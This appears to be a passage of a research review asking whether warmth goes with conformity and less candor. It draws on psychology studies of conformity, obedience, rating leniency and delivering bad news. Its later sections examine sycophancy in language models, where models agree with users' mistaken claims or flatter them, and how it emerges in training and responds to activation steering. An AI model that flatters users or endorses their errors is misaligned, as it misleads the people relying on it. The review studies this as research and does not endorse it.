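Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment at the University of Bern, with five accomplices for each participant. The accomplices gave a wrong answer on six of the ten tasks. Participants were wrong 33% of the time on those six, but almost never when the accomplices were right. A second group, who earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer, were wrong 25% of the time.

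All the participants then filled in questionnaires, and the researchers used the 202 valid cases to find out who had conformed most. Openness was the only Big Five trait reliably linked to conformity, and more open people conformed less. Agreeableness, intelligence and self-esteem were not reliably linked to it.

This result counts against a strong link between agreeableness and conformity, but not against a modest one, because the questionnaire had only two questions about each trait. If the true correlation is 0.20 and only half of the variation in the two-question score reflects real differences in agreeableness, the observed correlation would shrink to about 0.14 (0.20 times the square root of 0.5). A study of 202 people would detect a correlation of that size only about half the time, compared with about 80% of the time if it measured agreeableness perfectly. Franzen and Mader raise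 this measurement problem themselves and say that even the openness result needs replication.

*Assessing relationships between conformity and meta-traits in an Asch-like paradigm* (Kosloff, Irish and colleagues, 2017), which used a longer questionnaire, did find a link. Students rated how funny some unfunny cartoons were, 103 of them alone and 102 women among accomplices who praised the cartoons. The praise raised ratings a great deal, especially among people high in Stability, a broad trait that combines agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) gives the correlation between Stability and conformity as 0.34. According to Franzen and Mader, women who scored high on agreeableness, taken by itself, also conformed more.

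Calling a dull cartoon funny is less clearly false than misjudging the length of a line, and people may find a joke funnier when others seem to enjoy it. The cartoon study may therefore measure willingness to go along with other people's tastes more than willingness to deny a plain fact.

### Obeying a game-show host

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s put participants under pressure from an authority instead of a group. The experimenter told each participant to ask another person questions and punish each mistake with a stronger electric shock. Participants didn't know that the shocks were fake or that the other person was an actor.

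A French team later moved the procedure to a television studio, with a well-known weather presenter as the authority. Participants believed they were helping to test a new game show. They asked 27 questions to a contestant in a closed chamber, who got 24 wrong. After each wrong answer, they raised the shock by 20 volts, up to 460. They heard grunts from 80 volts, then screams and pleas to stop, and finally silence. If they hesitated, the host told them to go on, up to five times.

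In the standard version, 81% of participants continued to the highest shock. For *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm*, Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues (2015) reached 66 of the participants by phone about eight months later, presenting the call as an opinion poll. It included a personality questionnaire in which people rated how well 40 adjectives described them. More agreeable people had tended to give stronger shocks (a correlation of 0.26), as had more conscientious people (0.34). The other three traits had no reliable link to shock strength.

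A correlation of 0.26 is small. Its square is 0.07, so differences in agreeableness account for about 7% of the variation in how strong a shock participants gave, measured by rank. For two participants picked at random, guessing that the more agreeable one gave the stronger shock would be right roughly 58% of the time, ignoring ties.

The true figure is also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval, the range of correlations reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.03 to 0.47, so agreeableness could explain anywhere from almost none of the variation to about 22% of it. With 66 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.24 to be statistically significant, so a study of this size could detect a true correlation of 0.15 only by overestimating it. The result also depends on the personalities of very few people, because only about 16 of the 69 participants the researchers tried to reach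 had stopped before the end.

Because participants answered the questionnaire eight months after the studio session, it couldn't have influenced their behavior there. But the session could have affected their answers, since someone who remembered shocking a screaming stranger might have wanted to describe themselves as kind. Bègue and colleagues can't rule this out, though they argue that personality is fairly stable and that any effect would have faded by then.

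Even if the link between agreeableness and obedience is real, it is hard to attribute to kindness, because the contestant was begging the participants to stop and sympathy for him should have made agreeable people disobey. Perhaps they found it harder to defy the host in front of an audience, which would mean their politeness outweighed their compassion. The fifth prompt, "you can't make him lose", also gave them a reason to continue that sounded kind. The study measured only overall agreeableness, so it can't separate these explanations. The stronger result for conscientiousness suggests that following rules mattered at least as much as being nice.

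The host's presence seems to have mattered much more than either trait. When the host left the stage early in the game, only 28% obeyed to the end, although just seven people took part in that version. Bègue and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bocchiaro and others in which participants could refuse an unethical request and report it. None of its standard personality measures distinguished those who obeyed from those who didn't.

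### When the questionnaire already counts yielding

People who score high on the compliance facet of Costa and McCrae's inventory have already said that they tend to back down. If they then back down in a laboratory, this shows that they described themselves accurately, but it may show little about whether kindness makes people yield.

A small calculation shows how much this overlap could matter. Suppose that the inventory's six facets of agreeableness count equally, that each correlates at 0.30 with every other, and that only compliance affects yielding, with a correlation of 0.30. The other five facets will then correlate with yielding at 0.09 each (0.30 times 0.30), simply because they tend to accompany compliance. The total agreeableness score will correlate with yielding at

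(0.30 + 5 · 0.09) / √(6 + 30 · 0.30) ≈ 0.19

A researcher could therefore find a correlation of about 0.2 between agreeableness and conformity even if sympathy, altruism and trust had no effect on conformity.

This problem affects some studies more than others. Kosloff and colleagues used a short form of Costa and McCrae's inventory, so the overlap may explain some of their result. The overlap is probably smaller in the game-show study, because its adjective list has no separate compliance scale. Its agreeableness score depends on words like "kind" and "cooperative", though "cooperative" still comes close to describing obedience.

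### Conformity that isn't behavior

Researchers sometimes support the link between agreeableness and conformity with two studies from 2002, but neither observed whether people gave way to others. *Higher-order factors of the Big Five predict conformity* (DeYoung, Peterson and Higgins, 2002) studied 245 students and 222 other people in Toronto. Stability strongly predicted "conformity", with standardized coefficients of 0.98 and 0.69 in the two groups (a coefficient of 1 means that conformity rises by one standard deviation for each standard deviation of Stability, with the other predictor held constant).

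They measured conformity with two questionnaires about common misdeeds such as lying, gossiping, cheating and littering. People who denied doing these things counted as conformists because they claimed to live up to society's moral ideals. Psychologists designed such questionnaires to catch people who exaggerate their virtues, but DeYoung and colleagues argue that most of the differences in scores reflect real differences in behavior. If so, many of these conformists really do lie less, and the study is evidence that Stability goes with honesty, almost the opposite of what its title suggests.

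The detailed results for the students support this reading. On the longer questionnaire, straightforwardness was the facet of agreeableness most strongly correlated with conformity, at 0.54, while compliance correlated at only 0.30. The correlations for tender-mindedness, the facet for sympathy, and for a separate scale called Warmth were 0.11 and 0.09, neither reliably different from zero.

Older experiments give some support to the study's use of the word "conformity", because people who gave very virtuous answers on a questionnaire were also more easily swayed by those around them. But when Franzen and Mader added a questionnaire of this kind to their analysis of the line task, it didn't help predict who would conform.

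The other study, *The Big Five personality factors and personal values* (Roccas, Sagiv and colleagues, 2002), asked 246 students what mattered to them. Bègue and colleagues cite its correlation of 0.20 between agreeableness and conformity, but this only shows that more agreeable students thought it somewhat more important to conform. A person can value fitting in and still name the correct line when the rest of a group names the wrong one. Agreeableness was also most strongly linked to other values, benevolence and tradition, while conformity was among the values most closely linked to conscientiousness.

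### Persuasion and trust

An agreeable person might also give way because someone has persuaded them. Bègue and colleagues describe an unpublished 2008 dissertation by Habashi and Wegener, in which a persuasive message influenced highly agreeable people more than it influenced others, whether its arguments were good or bad. This sounds like yielding, since someone weighing the arguments should respond more to good ones. Yet the dissertation's title presents the finding as preliminary evidence that agreeableness is "more closely related to responsiveness than conformity". Perhaps Habashi and Wegener meant that agreeable people pay closer attention to whoever is speaking. The finding is too unclear to support much of an argument either way.

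Newer experiments have tested far more people. Eck and Gebauer (2022), in *A sociocultural norm perspective on Big Five prediction*, propose that agreeable people are more likely to do something when it is normal in their society, and that open people are less likely to. Eck (2021), in *Data, data-analysis scripts, and research materials from the article*, describes the three experiments behind this proposal, in which a total of 7,404 participants did a task the researchers had designed to study norms. Agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness predicted following the norm, while openness predicted departing from it.

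These experiments suggest that the link is probably not an accident of small samples. It could still be weak, because experiments averaging almost 2,500 people can detect correlations as small as 0.04. Following a norm is also a milder form of conformity than contradicting one's own eyes, since participants may have no firm view on the matter.

The researchers attribute agreeable people's conformity to social trust, and open people's independence to a habit of thinking for themselves. Someone who trusts other people has a reason to treat a common opinion as evidence, so they may be sincerely changing their mind rather than trying to please anyone.

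Agreeable people probably yield slightly more than others, but the link is weak, the line task didn't detect it, and conscientious people yield about as much. Capuano and Chekroun reviewed 48 articles published since 2004 and concluded that the evidence on personality is still inconsistent and that the situation matters more. For example, people conform more when the majority belongs to their own group and less when the question is moral.

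### Yielding in public and changing one's mind

When three colleagues insist that Priya's total is right, Tom might drop his objection to avoid a scene but still believe the total is wrong. Psychologists call this compliance (a broader use of the word than the questionnaire's) or public conformity. He might instead change his mind because three people are unlikely to have made the same mistake, which is called acceptance or private conformity. Tom is being dishonest only in the first case.

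Compliance and acceptance have different causes. People comply because they want others' approval (normative influence). They accept a view because they are unsure and treat other people's answers as information (informational influence). In *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018) separated the two by looking for influence in public and in private. They found both in the same people. Compliance also increased with the size of the majority.

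We can't tell from a single answer given aloud which kind of conformity occurred. The fall from 33% to 25% when participants in Bern were paid suggests that some of the unpaid participants gave answers they knew were wrong, because a person who believes a wrong answer has no reason to change it for a franc. But payment may also have made people look more carefully, and a franc may have been too little to outweigh the embarrassment of disagreeing with five people.

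Capuano and Chekroun describe a study of 59 young children that used a more direct method. The children watched videos of adults saying which of two animals had more dots, then gave their own answers while an eye-tracker recorded where they looked. If a child gave the adults' wrong answer while looking at the right animal, the researchers classed this as going along for social reasons. If the child also looked at the wrong animal, the researchers inferred that the adults had convinced the child.

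Research on agreeableness has rarely made this distinction. Participants in the line task and the group version of the cartoon study answered in front of other people, and those in the game show acted before a host and an audience. If agreeable people yield to keep the peace, they say things they don't believe under pressure but keep an accurate private view, whereas if they yield out of trust, as Eck and Gebauer suggest, they stay honest but adopt other people's mistakes.

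Sycophancy looks more like public yielding when the model still answers the same question correctly if the user gives no opinion. But the model could also be treating the user's belief as evidence, as a trusting person would. This is more plausible for a difficult medical question than for the capital of France.

A researcher could look for the difference with a follow-up question, which would work somewhat like the eye-tracker. After a model has agreed that the capital of France is London, the user might ask which city to travel to for a meeting at the French finance ministry. If the model answers Paris, it agreed only in words and still relies on the right fact. If it answers London, it has carried the user's mistake into its later reasoning.

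## Are agreeable people less accurate or less candid?

Someone who names the wrong line to match a group may still know which line is right. Similarly, agreeable people might say fewer true things because they know less than others, or because they know just as much but keep some of it to themselves. Warmth goes with lower accuracy in the first case and with less candor in the second. If they are only holding back, they could still tell the truth in a setting that made it easier to say.

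### What agreeable people know

Tests of ability and knowledge can answer much of this question. In their 2023 book *Of Anchors & Sails*, Stanek and Ones pooled earlier research to estimate 3,543 links between 79 personality traits and 97 mental abilities. Agreeableness had the fewest and smallest links of the Big Five traits.

*Personality-Intelligence Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) averaged 375 samples with 329,621 people in total and found a correlation of −0.01 between agreeableness and general mental ability. On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15 points, someone one standard deviation above average in agreeableness would be expected to score about 0.15 points below average. Agreeableness has a correlation of 0.01 with general knowledge and 0.02 with verbal ability.

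Compassion and politeness can have opposite effects that are not visible in a total agreeableness score, and at first sight that is the case here. The table gives the correlations, corrected for the imprecision of the tests.

| Ability or knowledge | Agreeableness | Compassion | Compassion, without Project Talent | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General mental ability | −0.01 | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
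| Working out rules from examples | −0.02 | 0.13 | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| Vocabulary | −0.04 | 0.28 | 0.02 | −0.13 |
| Mathematics knowledge | −0.15 | 0.16 | no data | −0.16 |

About 99% of the people behind the 0.26 correlation for compassion came from Project Talent, a huge survey of American high-school students that began in 1960. When Stanek and Ones (2023) repeated the analysis without it in *Personality-Intelligence Relations Excluding Project Talent*, the correlation fell to −0.01. The remaining 16 samples contain only 3,021 people, but that is enough to make a true correlation of 0.26 in those populations very unlikely.

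It is hard to say which figure is closer to the truth. Project Talent was large and representative, but it was a single survey of teenagers, and its questions about compassion may have measured something slightly different from what modern questions measure. Neither figure is evidence that compassionate people are less able than others.

Politeness has a few negative links, which also rest on very little independent evidence. All the data on mathematics, and apparently nearly all the data on vocabulary, come from two samples totaling 71,946 people. If the mathematics figure is right, someone one standard deviation above average in politeness would score, on average, at about the 44th percentile in mathematics instead of the 50th.

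Stanek and Ones suggest that holding back rude remarks may use up mental resources, or that very able people may have less need of good manners. If the first idea were right, polite people should also score lower on general mental ability, but their scores are average. A better explanation may be that agreeable people have different interests and so have studied different subjects. They know somewhat less than others about mathematics and general science, but more about the life sciences (a correlation of 0.21, from a much smaller group).

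So agreeable people know about as much as everyone else. But the answers to a vocabulary test don't hurt anyone's feelings, so these results are weak evidence of what agreeable people will say when the truth is unwelcome.

### Higher marks from agreeable raters

Performance reviews are a better test of candor because they require people to record an opinion of someone else. *Conscientiousness and agreeableness as predictors of rating leniency* (Bernardin, Cooke and Villanova, 2000) studied 111 students who evaluated their peers. More agreeable students gave higher ratings (r = 0.33), and more conscientious students gave lower ones (r = −0.37). The highest ratings came from students who were high in agreeableness and low in conscientiousness.

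Later research supports the link. Diaz, in *Personality and rater bias*, cites a meta-analysis by Harari and others in which raters' Big Five traits together accounted for 6% to 22% of the variation in job performance ratings. Agreeableness had more influence than the other four traits, according to Lab Manager's *Supervisors personality traits can have an outsized influence on job performance appraisal*.

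What looks like leniency in agreeable people's ratings could partly be an accurate report of better treatment, though, since people may behave better toward a pleasant colleague. *Impact of Rater Personality on Transformational and Transactional Leadership Ratings* (2012) gives some support to this idea. In real workplaces, agreeable people rated their leaders more favorably than others did, but an experiment in which every participant judged the same leadership behavior found no significant effect of personality.

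### Rating a manager who did badly

To test whether agreeable people inflate their ratings, researchers need to show everyone the same poor performance. Randall and Sharples, in *The impact of rater agreeableness and rating context*, did this with 230 British government employees, most of them junior managers. Each read half a page about a manager who had handled a situation badly, then rated him from 1 to 9 on initiative, maximizing profit and looking after his employees.

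All but 20 of the participants expected to give their ratings face to face to the man they were rating, an accomplice of the researchers. They had already seen him, and he had smiled but not spoken. They had also read his assessment of his own performance, which he rated accurately in some groups, as satisfactory in others and as excellent in the rest. Half of them also expected to work with him afterwards.

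Agreeable participants gave the manager higher ratings in all these groups. Agreeableness explained 39% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.62. This is much stronger than the link Bernardin and colleagues found among students, perhaps because everyone here judged the same performance and so had fewer other reasons to disagree.

The flattery was mild, however, as it was for the grieving writer's essay. Among participants who saw the "satisfactory" self-rating and expected no further contact, the most agreeable gave the manager an average total of 7.6 on a scale from 3 to 27, and those of middling agreeableness gave him 6.0. Even the most agreeable raters were telling him he had done badly. The statistical effect is large because most people's ratings were close together.

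Ratings were also higher among participants who read that the manager thought he had done well, although the description of what he had done was the same. This resembles sycophancy, because their ratings moved toward a mistaken opinion he had already expressed. But participants low in agreeableness did this too. Agreeable participants rated him higher to begin with, and in most comparisons his opinion raised their ratings by about the same amount as everyone else's.

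One weakness is that participants filled in the agreeableness questionnaire after rating the manager. Someone who had just given a generous rating might then have described themselves as generous, which would make the link look stronger than it is.

### A kinder opinion or a kinder report?

As with the grieving writer's essay, a generous mark could reflect either a sincere opinion or a lack of candor.

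Among the 20 participants who didn't expect to meet the manager, agreeableness had no reliable link with the ratings. If agreeable people simply saw poor work in a better light, they should have rated it higher in this group too. With only 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest link. But it would have detected a correlation of 0.62 about 85% of the time. The absence of one suggests that most of the leniency came from expecting to face the manager. These participants were also free of the study's other pressures, so the meeting may not be the only reason.

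Randall and Sharples think the agreeable raters wanted to avoid conflict. They point to earlier research in which managers judged their employees accurately in private but gave different ratings in public. But they didn't ask participants about their motives, and one of their results fits the explanation poorly. If agreeable participants wanted to avoid conflict, they should have raised their marks especially steeply when the manager thought he was excellent and they expected to work with him again. On the whole, they didn't. Perhaps a single face-to-face meeting was already enough to worry them.

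Diaz cites *Rater Rating‐Level Bias and Accuracy in Performance Appraisals* (Bernardin, Thomason and colleagues, 2015) as evidence that more agreeable raters are less accurate. But a rating that is too high counts as inaccurate whatever the rater privately thinks. A manager who reads only the form can't tell whether an agreeable supervisor misjudged the employee or raised the rating to be polite.

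Together with the knowledge tests, this evidence suggests that warmth reduces people's knowledge only a little and their candor somewhat more. The finding about knowledge is much firmer because it rests on hundreds of samples, while the finding about candor depends heavily on one group of 20.

### Accountable to whom?

If agreeable people see the truth but hold it back, changing the situation should help. A common proposal is to make raters accountable, but its effect probably depends on whom they answer to. Randall and Sharples describe research in which raters became more lenient when they had to explain their ratings to the person they had rated. They also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that when people know the views of the audience they answer to, they shift their stated views toward them.

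An employee who believes he did well wants a high rating, while a senior manager who will compare the rating with sales figures wants an accurate one. Randall and Sharples therefore recommend holding raters accountable for their ratings and rewarding accuracy. They also suggest that raters shouldn't see an employee's self-rating until they have decided on their own, though earlier research found that employees dislike this.

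They even suggest that organizations use less agreeable raters where poor work could endanger people. That would make sense if agreeable people couldn't be frank. But the rating studies measured only what people did when left to themselves, and many of those people may never have tried, or learned, to be both frank and kind.

### Three days of honesty

Levine and Cohen (2018), in *You Can Handle the Truth*, randomly assigned people to follow one of three instructions in every conversation for three days: be honest, be kind, or be conscious of how they communicated. Other people predicted what following each instruction would be like.

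People expected three days of honesty to be unpleasant and to strain their relationships. Those who did it enjoyed it far more than predicted, felt more connected to others and reported less harm to their relationships. A later laboratory experiment produced similar results.

Participants were told to be honest but could still choose their words, and many presumably delivered unwelcome truths gently. The result therefore fits the idea that honesty and warmth can go together, but it doesn't establish how warm the participants seemed to the people they were talking to. Three days of ordinary conversation may also contain only a few truths that anybody would mind hearing, and being honest about the rest doesn't require giving up any warmth.

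Even so, the gap between prediction and experience matters for the argument that kindness and truth compete. Levine, Roberts and Cohen (2020) argue in *Difficult Conversations* that speakers overestimate the conflict. People delivering bad news or criticism see the conversation from their own side, as a choice between honesty and kindness, and give too little weight to how the information will help the listener in the long run.

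In terms of the polite-speech formula, Ann may be overestimating how much a blunt answer will hurt Bob. Suppose she thinks that hearing "bad" instead of "not terrible" will lower his happiness by 1.5 hearts, when it will really lower it by only half a heart. She then hedges whenever the weight she gives to informing him is below about 0.79, although with the correct figure she would hedge only below about 0.55. Between those two weights, she is vague because she has misjudged Bob, not because her goals really conflict.

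This would help to explain why agreeable raters are lenient. They may care no less about the truth than others do, but expect it to hurt more. More accurate expectations would reduce the conflict between kindness and truth, but not remove it. At a weight of 0.5, Ann would be right to hedge even with accurate numbers, if kindness meant only how good Bob thinks his poem is.

### Criticism that students act on

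*Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2014) tested a way of making criticism kinder without softening it. American seventh-graders wrote essays, and their teachers wrote critical comments on them. The researchers attached one of two notes to each essay. One said the teacher gave the comments because of high expectations and a belief that the student could meet them. The other said only that the comments were feedback on the essay.

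The teachers didn't know which student had received which note, so they couldn't have gone easier on one group. Any difference had to come from what the students thought the criticism meant.

In the first study, students could choose whether to revise their essays. The note about high expectations raised the share of Black students who did so from about one in six to about seven in ten, and the share of White students from roughly six in ten to nearly nine in ten. Only 44 students took part, about 11 in each group, so a single student could change a group's percentage by about nine points. Chance could easily explain the increase among White students, but not the one among Black students.

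In the second study, every student had to revise, and the note improved the quality of the final drafts. The effects were generally stronger for Black students, especially those who distrusted their school. The researchers think the note helped because students who receive harsh comments otherwise have to guess whether the teacher wants to help or thinks little of them.

Warmth depends on what a listener infers about the speaker's intentions, so this comes close to showing directly that a speaker can add warmth and leave the criticism intact. The note adds warmth as Ann's "I'm so glad you read it to me" does, but it also made the students more likely to use the criticism.

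However, the researchers assigned the notes at random, so some that said "I know you can do this" were probably insincere, because they went to students whose teachers had doubts. To use the method honestly outside an experiment, a teacher would have to find an encouraging statement that was true of each student, which takes more thought than copying the same sentence for everyone.

### Teaching doctors to give bad news

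Back, Arnold and colleagues (2007), in *Efficacy of Communication Skills Training for Giving Bad News and Discussing Transitions to Palliative Care*, studied a four-day residential workshop for trainee cancer specialists. Before and after the workshop, they recorded 115 of the trainees talking to actors who played patients.

Before the workshop, 16% of the trainees used the word "cancer" when they gave the actor the diagnosis, compared with 54% afterwards. The workshop also taught them to find out what the patient already understood and to respond to the patient's distress, and they used many more of these skills afterwards. They became more candid and more attentive to feelings at the same time, so before the workshop they had not reached a point where more of one required less of the other.

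Before training, five in six of these qualified doctors avoided the plain word, even though they knew the diagnosis and it was their job to convey it. After four days of practice, the share fell to nearly half. The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from trainees knowing what to expect the second time.

Results with real patients are less encouraging. Curtis, Back and colleagues tested similar training in a randomized trial (*Effect of Communication Skills Training for Residents and Nurse Practitioners on Quality of Communication With Patients With Serious Illness*, 2013). Patients of the trained doctors and nurse practitioners rated their clinicians' communication no higher than other patients did, and they reported slightly more symptoms of depression.

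One possible reason is that the training led the group to talk more candidly about dying, which made some patients sadder, at least in the short term. Another is that skills learned with actors fade on a busy ward. The trial can't separate these explanations, but it gives us reason not to assume that a reply which sounds both kind and candid to an expert will feel that way to the person who receives it.

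### When the truth is no use

In both the classroom and the clinic, the listener could act on the truth. A student can revise an essay, and a patient can choose a treatment or decide how to spend their remaining time. Because the information helps, it is easy to believe that the speaker means well.

It is harder to be both warm and candid about something the listener can't change. For example, the employee in Jensen and colleagues' research had only a suit that didn't fit to wear to his presentation. If a colleague said, "It doesn't fit, but I know you'll do well," the first half would still only make him nervous. High expectations wouldn't help either, since he can't meet them by changing his clothes.

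Speakers can often avoid lying by saying nothing about the suit and talking about the presentation instead. They are less candid but still honest, and the listener loses little because he couldn't have used the information anyway. This no longer works when he asks directly how he looks. Answering "Great" would be a lie, and answering "Your slides are excellent" would reveal the bad news he wanted to avoid.

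## Do models inherit the link from human text?

Trainee doctors learned to be kinder and more candid at the same time, so people can be warm without agreeing. But people may still write warmly mostly when they agree. If so, a language model trained on their writing would learn that link, and training it to be warmer would also make it agree more.

If models inherit the link between warmth and sycophancy from human text, it should appear in base models, which have only been pretrained, and prompting a model to be warm should be enough to make it more sycophantic. Training on warm examples should have the same effect even if none of them endorses a mistake, because the model already associates warmth with sycophancy.

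The claim might also explain errors that don't spare anyone's feelings, such as calling a piccolo a flute. People chatting with friends check fewer facts than people writing encyclopedias, so a model made to sound like a close friend could also pick up a friend's carelessness.

### People, moments and pages

Most research on agreeableness compares warm people with colder ones. Some experiments, such as the one with the grieving writer, compare people in different moments. A model learns from pages of text, and the link between warmth and agreement can be much stronger across pages than across people.

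Suppose everyone is equally warm and equally honest. Half of each person's messages are warm notes to upset friends, and the other half are cool work emails. Each person agrees with the reader in 80% of the notes and 40% of the emails. A psychologist comparing these people would find no link between warmth and agreement, because the people don't differ. Across the messages, though, the correlation between warm tone and agreement is about 0.41.

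Warmth and praise can be linked in text even if no one says anything dishonest. Suppose Bob posts his poem online and ten friends read it. The six who like it leave warm comments praising it, and the four who dislike it write nothing. A model trained on that page would get no examples of warm comments that find fault.

So although agreeable people were found to lie no more than others, and to conform only slightly more, we can infer little from that about what a model would learn from their writing. The most direct test would be to count how often warm passages in a large sample of pretraining text include agreement with someone who is wrong. Researchers don't appear to have done this, so the evidence has to come from the models.

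### Sycophancy before preference training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at each stage of training. They measured how often a model dropped a correct answer when the user pushed back, and how often it sided with the user's stated opinion when choosing between two options. They also gave each model requests for personal advice and other messages with no single right answer, and scored how often it validated the user's feelings, avoided direct guidance or accepted a doubtful premise. The table shows the average score across the three models, in percent.

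| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer | 68 | 55 | 52 | 52 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 72 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Flatters or defers when advising | 47 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

Base models agreed with the user's opinion 72% of the time, compared with about 50% for a model that ignored it. Preference training raised that rate in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. This fits the idea that models learn to agree from text, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that raters are the main cause.

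It is weaker evidence about warmth. Base models already tended to accept the user's premise, but emotional validation, the warmest of these behaviors, increased sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Developers choose the examples for that stage, and other chatbots wrote many of them. Those chatbots had already been through preference training, so raters may have influenced the three models indirectly.

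The high rate at which base models dropped correct answers is also hard to interpret. Base models haven't learned to hold a conversation, and Yang and colleagues had to filter out many malformed replies, so some of the reversals may reflect instability rather than deference.

### Playing an agreeable character

If models have learned from text that agreeable people agree, they should agree with users when a prompt asks them to play an agreeable character. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested this with 13 openly available models and 275 characters, ranging from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each model filled in a 40-item agreeableness questionnaire as each character. It then replied in character to 4,950 messages in which a user stated an opinion and invited agreement.

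In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with the user more often. The correlations in these nine ranged from 0.22 in MiniCPM4 8B to 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with everything, whichever character it played. The correlations were negative in the other three models, Gemma 3 1B (−0.20), Yi 6B (−0.29) and GPT-OSS 20B (−0.48).

A correlation of 0.87 is far higher than any found in research on people, but the effect is modest. Llama's characters agreed with the user 5% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. A character one standard deviation more agreeable would therefore agree about 7 points more often. In MiniCPM4, the same difference adds only about 1 point. The correlation can be high because averaging over thousands of messages removes most of the noise found in studies of people.

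The questionnaire also covers cooperation, meaning a preference for avoiding conflict, so part of the link comes from the definition, as it does with the compliance scale for people. A character described as an accommodating mediator is also a stereotype. The correlation between niceness and giving in may be far stronger in fiction and self-help books than in real people, in which case the models would have inherited the stereotype rather than the way agreeable people actually behave.

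More surprisingly, Llama agreed with the user 36% of the time when it had no character to play, more often than about 99% of its characters did. In all nine models with a positive correlation, the average character agreed less than the plain assistant. If human text were the main source of sycophancy, playing a kind human should bring out more of it than playing a chatbot. However, Shah and colleagues scored agreement by matching keywords, which may have missed some agreement expressed in a character's own voice. They also tested only opinions, so the results don't show that agreeable characters get more facts wrong.

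Prompts alone can produce the link, but they don't do so dependably. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), prompts that gave models a personality reliably changed how the models described themselves but had little consistent effect on their behavior, including sycophancy. The warm system prompt in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment also had inconsistent effects.

### Directions inside a model

Researchers can also look for the link inside a model. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents each word or piece of a word as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. To find a direction for warmth, researchers record the activations for many warm replies and many cold ones, average each set and subtract one average from the other. They can then steer the model by adding this difference to its activations as it writes:

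*h* → *h* + *c* · *v*

where *h* is the activation, *v* is the direction and *c* sets the strength. A negative *c* steers the model the other way.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, averaging (3, 2) for warm replies and (1, 1) for cold ones. The warmth direction is the difference, (2, 1). If the direction for agreement is (1, 0), steering toward warmth also moves the model toward agreement, because it raises the first number. Researchers usually measure this overlap with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles, and about 0.89 here. A researcher could subtract the shared part from the warmth direction and steer along what is left, (0, 1), which still adds some warmth but no agreement.

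In 2025, researchers working with Anthropic applied this method to character traits such as evil and sycophancy and called the results persona vectors. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give the model one prompt to show the trait and another to show its opposite, and a second model scores the replies so that only clear examples enter the averages.

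A prompt can build an overlap between praise and agreement into the vector derived from it. For example, the definition of sycophancy in *Steering at the Source* (2026) describes a model "emphasizing praise and agreement". A vector based on that definition will mix the two whether or not the model normally does.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for persona vectors in OLMo 3 at 17 points during pretraining. They could extract a working sycophancy vector after 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early in pretraining still steered the finished chatbot. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave similar results. Models therefore learn from text what a sycophant sounds like, long before any rater is involved.

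A model can know how sycophants talk without being sycophantic, and it can do either without linking sycophancy to warmth. When the researchers classified the sycophantic passages that the base models wrote, they rarely found emotional validation. Their prompts may partly explain this, but it matches Yang and colleagues' tests, where base models went along with premises and the comforting came later.

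Yang and colleagues also used a sycophancy direction to score the training data of their three models. The highest-scoring datasets tended to be subjective, with named characters and words like "pleased", "glad" and "fun", while the lowest-scoring ones were drier and more factual. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that warmth and sycophancy go together in text. But a high score shows only that a passage activates the sycophancy direction, not that anyone in it agrees with a mistake.

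For all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning, and ordinary pretraining text scored lowest on average. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains replies written by people, also scored below the fine-tuning and preference data for each model. If models inherit the link from text, earlier chatbots may have written some of that text.

### Steering toward happy and loving

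In 2026 Anthropic researchers published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *The Geometry of Yes*, a LessWrong post that follows up the study, they found directions for emotions such as happiness, fear and desperation. The directions for loving, happy and calm were linked to sycophancy. Steering away from positive emotions made Claude less sycophantic but also harsher.

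*The Geometry of Yes* repeats part of this experiment with Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B. It derives each emotion direction from 600 short stories and tests the models on 100 false or doubtful claims, such as delusions, bad business ideas and pseudoscience. Without steering, Qwen endorsed the claim about 20% of the time and Gemma about 17%. Steering toward the average of the happy, loving and proud directions made both models warmer and more sycophantic. Steering the other way made Qwen somewhat harsher, but Gemma didn't become harsh at any setting.

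One possible explanation is that positive emotion comes with a wish for approval. To test this, the experimenters built a direction from approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing. Steering along it raised sycophancy to about 80% in Qwen and 62% in Gemma. After they removed the part it shared with positive emotion, steering along it no longer raised sycophancy, and the replies stayed warm. When they instead removed approval-seeking from the positive emotion direction, steering along what was left still raised sycophancy.

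According to the post, the approval-seeking remainder lowers sycophancy, but in Qwen the sycophancy rate ended at about 18%, hardly below where it started. It is safer to conclude that a model can move in this direction, and keep a warm tone, without agreeing more. The same language model judged both tone and agreement, and it may have rated some replies as warm because they agreed with the user.

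Happiness and pride are also different from warmth toward a listener, and pleasant emotion doesn't always increase agreement. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, separated how pleasant an emotion is from how intense it is. On political questions, their model agreed with the user 78% of the time, and steering it toward unpleasant emotion cut this to 47%, as the Claude result would suggest. But on questions about language research, agreement fell from 97% to 91% when they steered the model toward unpleasant emotion, and to 85% when they steered it toward pleasant emotion.

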